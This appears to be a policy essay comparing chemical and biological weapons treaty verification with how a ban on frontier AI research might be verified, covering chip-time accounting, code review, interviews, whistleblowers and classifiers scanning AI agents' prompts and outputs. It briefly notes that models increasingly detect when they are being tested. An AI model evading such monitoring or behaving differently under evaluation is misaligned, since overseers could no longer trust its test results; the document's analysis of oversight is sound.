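Perry Robinson worried that governments might neglect their duty to apply the criterion, because applying it is difficult and expensive and the danger did not seem immediate. He considered Britain's efforts unmatched, yet the British authority's report for 1998 did not expressly mention the criterion. His evidence is more than 25 years old, and some authorities may have improved since. But the incentive he described remains, because an official who spends a year looking for misuse of unlisted chemicals will usually have no results to report.

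An AI agreement would probably divide the work in the same way. An international agency could inspect large declared data centres, while national officials dealt with the thousands of small groups whose chips no agency could track. Since small experiments have produced many important methods, the national officials would have the harder job and face less scrutiny.

### Challenge inspections and what Syria left out

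Under the CWC, any member can request a challenge inspection of any facility in another member state at short notice, including suspicious sites that nobody has declared, and the other state has no right to refuse. No state had ever used this power when Scher wrote about it in June 2026. The OPCW still keeps its staff ready, as its first review conference asked, and reports on their readiness to the Executive Council, for example in its *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025).

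A state that requests a challenge inspection accuses another state, in front of every other member, of cheating. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused can present itself as vindicated. That may be why no state has requested one. The possibility of an inspection could still deter violations, but there is no good way to measure how much.

Syria is the clearest example of what routine inspection can miss. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared a weapons programme, and the OPCW oversaw its destruction. By 2016 the destruction seemed complete, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. OPCW investigations later proved that Syria had broken the convention and used chemical weapons several times since 2014. The convention's members tried for years to bring Syria into compliance, without success, until a new government pledged full cooperation in 2025.

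In March 2026 Adedeji Ebo told the UN Security Council that more than a hundred sites beyond those Syria had declared may have been involved in its old programme (Rev, *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26*, 2026). The OPCW plans to visit them all. Its inspectors had been careful about the declared sites, but they had started from a list written by the Syrian government, and they could learn much of the truth only after that government fell. In Iraq, too, inspectors could only infer from the accounts of growth medium what a defection later revealed.

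### A purpose test without inspectors

According to Perry Robinson, the BWC's negotiators left inspections out of the treaty in the early 1970s because they could not agree that an international system would be worth its cost. They settled for procedures that let a member ask for consultations or make a complaint.

Cuba used the first of these in 1997, when it alleged that the United States had deliberately infested Cuban crops with thrips, a small insect pest. Members met under a British chairman and reported that it had "not proved possible to reach a definitive conclusion". Cuba said it was satisfied. The process worked quite well as diplomacy, but it did not settle whether anyone had broken the treaty.

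The Soviet Union was a much more serious case. By the mid-1980s, persuasive evidence was accumulating that it had violated the BWC, and the other members had no inspectors to send. Some Reagan administration officials began to find abandoning the treaty attractive. This and the later revelations about Iraq prompted the treaty's supporters to reconsider verification.

The members set up a group of government experts in September 1991. It met four times in Geneva and identified 21 measures that might help (Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts, *Report*, 1993). The experts left some technical questions for later, including the identity of agents and "types and quantities", according to a paper from the BWC Special Conference (1994). More than twenty years after the drafters made types and quantities part of the ban, governments were still working out how an inspector would apply the test.

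The 1994 conference opened negotiations on a protocol, an additional treaty that might include verification. Supporters wanted one partly to protect the convention against false alarms. Perry Robinson wanted a protocol "with real teeth, not just another declaration". He warned that without a credible way to investigate a grave accusation, governments might suddenly lose confidence in the convention, even if the accusation was false.

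Industry worried about inspections, especially of biotechnology plants that made chemicals rather than organisms. Perry Robinson suggested that the OPCW could inspect those plants instead, since the CWC also covers toxins. Western governments disagreed among themselves, and negotiators would also have to accommodate the positions of China and India.

The talks collapsed in 2001, when the Bush administration rejected the proposed mechanism after seven years of negotiation, according to Responsible Statecraft. The magazine adds that verification is hard regardless of a government's politics, because biological research is dual-use, thousands of institutions do it, and a government could hide a weapons programme in anything from a factory to a university laboratory. An inspector who found nothing at one site would learn little about the others.

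Biological weapons nevertheless did not spread as widely as many commentators had feared. Richard Guthrie, who writes daily reports on the BWC's meetings, gives the convention a major part of the credit in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). A norm can evidently do some good without inspectors. It is less clear that an AI ban could rely on a norm alone, because armies may have had little use for biological weapons anyway, whereas AI companies compete to sell more capable models.

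### The BWC talks in late 2026

The members of the BWC took up verification again in 2022, when they created a working group to strengthen the convention. Verification is one of the group's seven topics, and the group can adopt its report only by consensus.

American policy then seemed to change. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to strengthen the convention, and proposed an AI-driven verification system. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* calls this unexpected after more than two decades of opposition. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that Russia called the proposal "brilliant". The working group still failed to finish its report that December (CBW Events, *Closure of WG7, some reflections*, 2025), so it scheduled more meetings for 2026.

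The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) would set up a further working group to develop verification measures, but it would not create any inspections itself, even if finalised. The new group would consider compulsory declarations, site visits, remote methods, ways to investigate allegations, and whether the BWC should have its own organisation. The BWC currently has a support office with four full-time posts, which the draft would increase to seven.

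Under the October 2025 text, the new group would report its recommendations to the review conference after next, which is due in 2032, sixty years after the convention opened for signature.

The working group made some progress in August 2026. The American delegation questioned the words "legally-binding" in the section on verification, and Iran and Russia had objected to parts of the draft report in recent sessions, but on the last day delegates readily accepted a Dutch diplomat's compromise on what the future group should discuss. According to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations, the compromise follows the structure of Article I of the convention, with one item on prohibited activities, one on agents and toxins, "including quantities", and one on equipment and means of delivery.

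By the end of August, delegates had provisionally agreed on almost all of the verification topics and, at least informally, on 93.5 percent of the whole report. But these agreements hold only if delegates also agree on the rest, and the most stubborn dispute is about trade. Some governments want easier access to biological materials and technology, while others insist on their right to refuse exports (Nuclear Threat Initiative, *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up*, 2026). Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding" (quoted in CBW Events, *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections*, 2026).

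The group's last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to reach consensus that week.

### What inspectors could observe in AI research

Scher's study, the most thorough on how governments might verify a ban on AI research, catalogues 28 possible mechanisms. Some already exist, such as rewards for whistleblowers, and others need years of technical work. Scher deliberately leaves open which research an agreement should ban, so the catalogue is useful for many kinds of agreement, but how well several of the mechanisms work depends on what is banned. Under a ban on all new training, inspectors would only have to tell training from ordinary use of a model, whereas under a ban by purpose they would have to tell permitted training runs from banned ones.

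Scher groups the verification mechanisms by target, such as secret projects or declared companies. For a ban based on purpose, it matters more whether a mechanism shows what researchers do, what they produce, or why they do the work.

Most of the technical proposals rely on observing activity. In the simplest, software could classify what a chip is doing from its power draw, its memory use and which organisation is using it. This needs little access to confidential information, and cloud companies already offer similar tools to detect unauthorised cryptocurrency mining. But two experiments with opposite aims can draw the same power, so power draw alone may not show inspectors what an experiment is for.

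Inspectors can learn more by reviewing the training code. The draft agreement would already have them compare the code with its approved list, while Scher would have them look for methods that are both new and relevant to frontier AI. Such a review would help even against a secret project, because the largest clusters would be monitored, and anyone using a forbidden discovery on one would have to show inspectors the code.

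At companies whose ordinary work is close to the banned kind, Scher would go further and have an AI system screen all research code, experiment logs and documents. The system could report only what mattered for compliance, for example that a program "implements a novel training algorithm", without passing on the details. Outsiders would have to be confident that the review happened every time and that the system was competent and honest. The second condition would be hard to meet, since the reason for such an agreement would be distrust of advanced AI systems.

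Inspectors could also check how capable models are. If an agreement had frozen both computation and research, models should stop getting better. An unexplained improvement in a company's models would suggest that someone had broken one of the limits, and outside testers could detect it without seeing the research. They would need access to the model, however, so this method would miss a project that stays secret. It is also hard to tell which gains are unexplained, because no one can reliably predict how capable a model will be from the amount of computation and data used to train it. Models are also increasingly able to detect when they are being tested. Scher therefore treats a surprising score only as a reason to investigate.

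Inspectors mostly have to ask people to find out why researchers did something. The CWC gives inspectors the right to interview staff at a facility, and Scher proposes the same for AI researchers, perhaps with an official from the researcher's own country present to prevent abuse. Whistleblowers can volunteer information that an interviewer would not know to ask about. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays them between 10 and 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For AI, Scher suggests adding anonymous channels and offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

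Companies could also have five or more employees from different divisions periodically sign a statement that no forbidden research is active or planned. This would require few resources and would make an honest employee think twice, but Scher expects it to be ineffective against a highly competent adversary.

Registered research plans are more promising. Researchers would submit a plan before starting, and the authority would check it against the rules, probably with automated help to keep waits short. This would mainly stop people from breaking the ban by accident. It would also make forbidden work harder to excuse, because either the authority had misjudged the plan or the researchers had evaded the system. Reviewers would still have to predict where the research might lead, which is also a weakness of the MIRI agreement's Article VIII.

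### Telling alignment from capabilities research

Inspectors would have the best chance of recognising a false purpose at a declared laboratory by comparing the registered plan with what happened afterwards. CWC inspectors do something similar when they check whether quantities are "consistent with needs for the declared purpose". The table gives a judgement of each kind of evidence.

| Evidence | What it could reveal | Value for telling alignment from capabilities research |
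|---|---|---|
| Chip activity | That training or experiments are under way | Very low |
| Training code | That a method is new, and roughly what it does | Moderate: high where a project should need only standard methods |
| Tests of models | An unexplained gain in capabilities | Low: the gain looks the same whatever the aim |
| Plans compared with code and logs | Work that does not fit its declared purpose | High |
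| Interviews and whistleblowers | What people believed the work was for | High, as long as people understand the work |

Suppose a team registers a plan to make a model deceive its users less often, naming the model, the methods, the amount of computation and the measurements that will show whether it worked. If nearly all its experiments then compare the cost of different training methods, the team might have a good explanation, since research often changes direction. But it should have amended the plan, and an inspector can raise that without claiming to know the team's motives.

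The harder case is a team that did exactly what it had promised and also found a cheaper way to train models. The code, logs, measurements and honest interview answers would all fit the declared purpose. Inspectors could not determine whether the team had hoped for the saving all along. The effect test in paragraph 4 of the specimen clause would help, because inspectors could at least measure the size of the saving.

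Inspectors could check a yearly balance of chip time, like the CWC's yearly balance of chemicals. A laboratory with 1,000 H100s has 8.76 million chip-hours a year. Suppose its records show 5 million hours spent answering users' questions, 2.4 million on registered alignment projects, and 0.9 million when chips were idle or under repair. About 460,000 hours, or 5 percent, are missing. At 40 percent utilisation, that is roughly 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, enough for about 650 experiments the size of GPT-2's training run. About half of the innovations in Barnett's study needed no more compute than one such experiment.

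A 5 percent error in accounting for chip time would matter much more to AI research than a 5 percent error in a few kilograms of nerve agent matters to an army. AI inspectors would therefore need far more exact records than chemical inspectors do, collected automatically from the chips. Even perfect records would show only that every hour of chip time had been labeled with a purpose. Someone would still have to examine a sample of the projects to check whether the labels were true.

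When Scher wrote, the people who could advance frontier AI probably numbered in the thousands or tens of thousands, few enough for an agency to know who most of them were. Interviews will become less useful as AI systems take over more of the research, because a researcher who designs an experiment knows its purpose, but a manager who supervises hundreds of AI agents could truthfully say they don't.

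Inspectors would then depend more on monitoring the systems' own work, including any written reasoning. Classifiers could scan the prompts, tools and outputs on monitored chips for signs of forbidden research. Companies could fairly easily add this category to the scans they already run, but Scher thinks proving to a foreign inspector that the scan covered everything would be much harder. However, people object less to constant surveillance of an AI agent than of a scientist.

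These scans would probably be better at detecting AI research than at identifying its purpose. An agent debugging a training program for an alignment team may write much the same text as one doing so for a product team. The monitoring software would need a record of which registered project each agent belonged to, so that it could compare the agent's task with the project's plan.

### Undeclared data centres

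This section has so far assumed that inspectors know where the laboratory is. Scher concludes that the hardest problem is an undeclared data centre, which could run both experiments and AI systems that propose new ones. Syria posed a similar problem, though an AI site might be smaller. A research cluster needs few chips by industry standards, and satellites or inspectors would find little evidence of it beyond the chips and the building.

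The danger grows as AI systems become better at doing research. Until they can do most of it, a secret project needs skilled people as well as chips, and colleagues elsewhere can notice that those people are gone, or the people themselves can change their minds or reveal the project. Once a capable enough model exists, a secret project needs only the chips and a copy of the model. Scher therefore also considers limiting the development and spread of such models, preferably before any agreement begins. AI systems already do a growing part of the leading companies' research, so it may soon be too late for that precaution.

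For detecting secret projects, Scher has the most confidence in whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence gathering. Arms control has long relied on intelligence. Nuclear arms treaties from SALT I in the 1970s to New START expressly allowed each side to watch the other with its own satellites and sensors, and forbade interference with them. The International Atomic Energy Agency also reads published scientific papers for signs of undeclared nuclear work, and an AI agency could easily do the same.

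Scher would supplement this with international search warrants, perhaps approved by a judge whom the host country had accepted in advance. Having a judge decide might avoid some of the awkwardness that seems to have kept states from using challenge inspections. The agency could also pick some sites by lottery, an option Scher does not discuss, so that a visit would not imply an accusation and inspectors would stay in practice.

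Most people would presumably obey the law. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would reduce the worldwide effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, as companies and investors withdrew. A reduction that large would slow progress a great deal if research still depended mainly on human labour, but less if a small group could run as many copies of an AI researcher as its chips allowed.

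Scher is uncertain how easily governments could verify such a ban, and that uncertainty seems reasonable for a ban in general. A ban based on purpose is somewhat harder to verify, because at a secret site inspectors may need years just to prove that research is happening before they can try to determine its purpose.

### Privacy and abuse

A government could misuse many of these mechanisms. Scher names political repression, excessive surveillance, the suppression of legitimate research and leaks of sensitive information. Software that scans every prompt for forbidden AI research will also read what patients, lawyers and dissidents type, and a government could quietly add other topics to the search. Whistleblower channels carry much less risk because they collect only what somebody chooses to report.

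Researchers would face the heaviest monitoring. For the organisations most likely to do forbidden work, Scher considers monitoring software on employees' devices, resident auditors and secured offices without personal phones. An organisation can fall into this category because its lawful work resembles the banned kind, as it does at most alignment laboratories. Some good researchers would rather change fields than work under these conditions, which would harm the research that the permitted purposes exist to protect.

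The American nuclear regulator has stationed inspectors full time at every nuclear power plant since 1978, so resident auditors have a precedent in a peaceful industry. But a power plant does much the same thing every day, whereas an auditor at an alignment laboratory would see unpublished methods. Some of those methods might be what the ban was meant to contain, and each auditor would be one more person who could leak them.

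Automated review would reduce the number of people who see such things, but would make the system harder for outsiders to judge. The CWC has had this difficulty with human inspectors. Its confidentiality rules were so strict that Perry Robinson could not assess how well inspections worked and had to take the OPCW's director-general at his word. He also reported that British chemical companies had apparently found most of their fears about the inspections unfounded.

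AI companies might come to the same view, but they have more to lose from a leak than a chemical plant does, because a training method can be worth a lot and be short enough to send in an email. Trials would be a cheap way to find out. The BWC's draft report encourages governments to test verification measures with willing companies before anyone agrees to make them compulsory. A few AI laboratories could do the same now by letting outside reviewers compare a year of registered plans with the code and logs, and publishing how often the reviewers could tell what a project was for.
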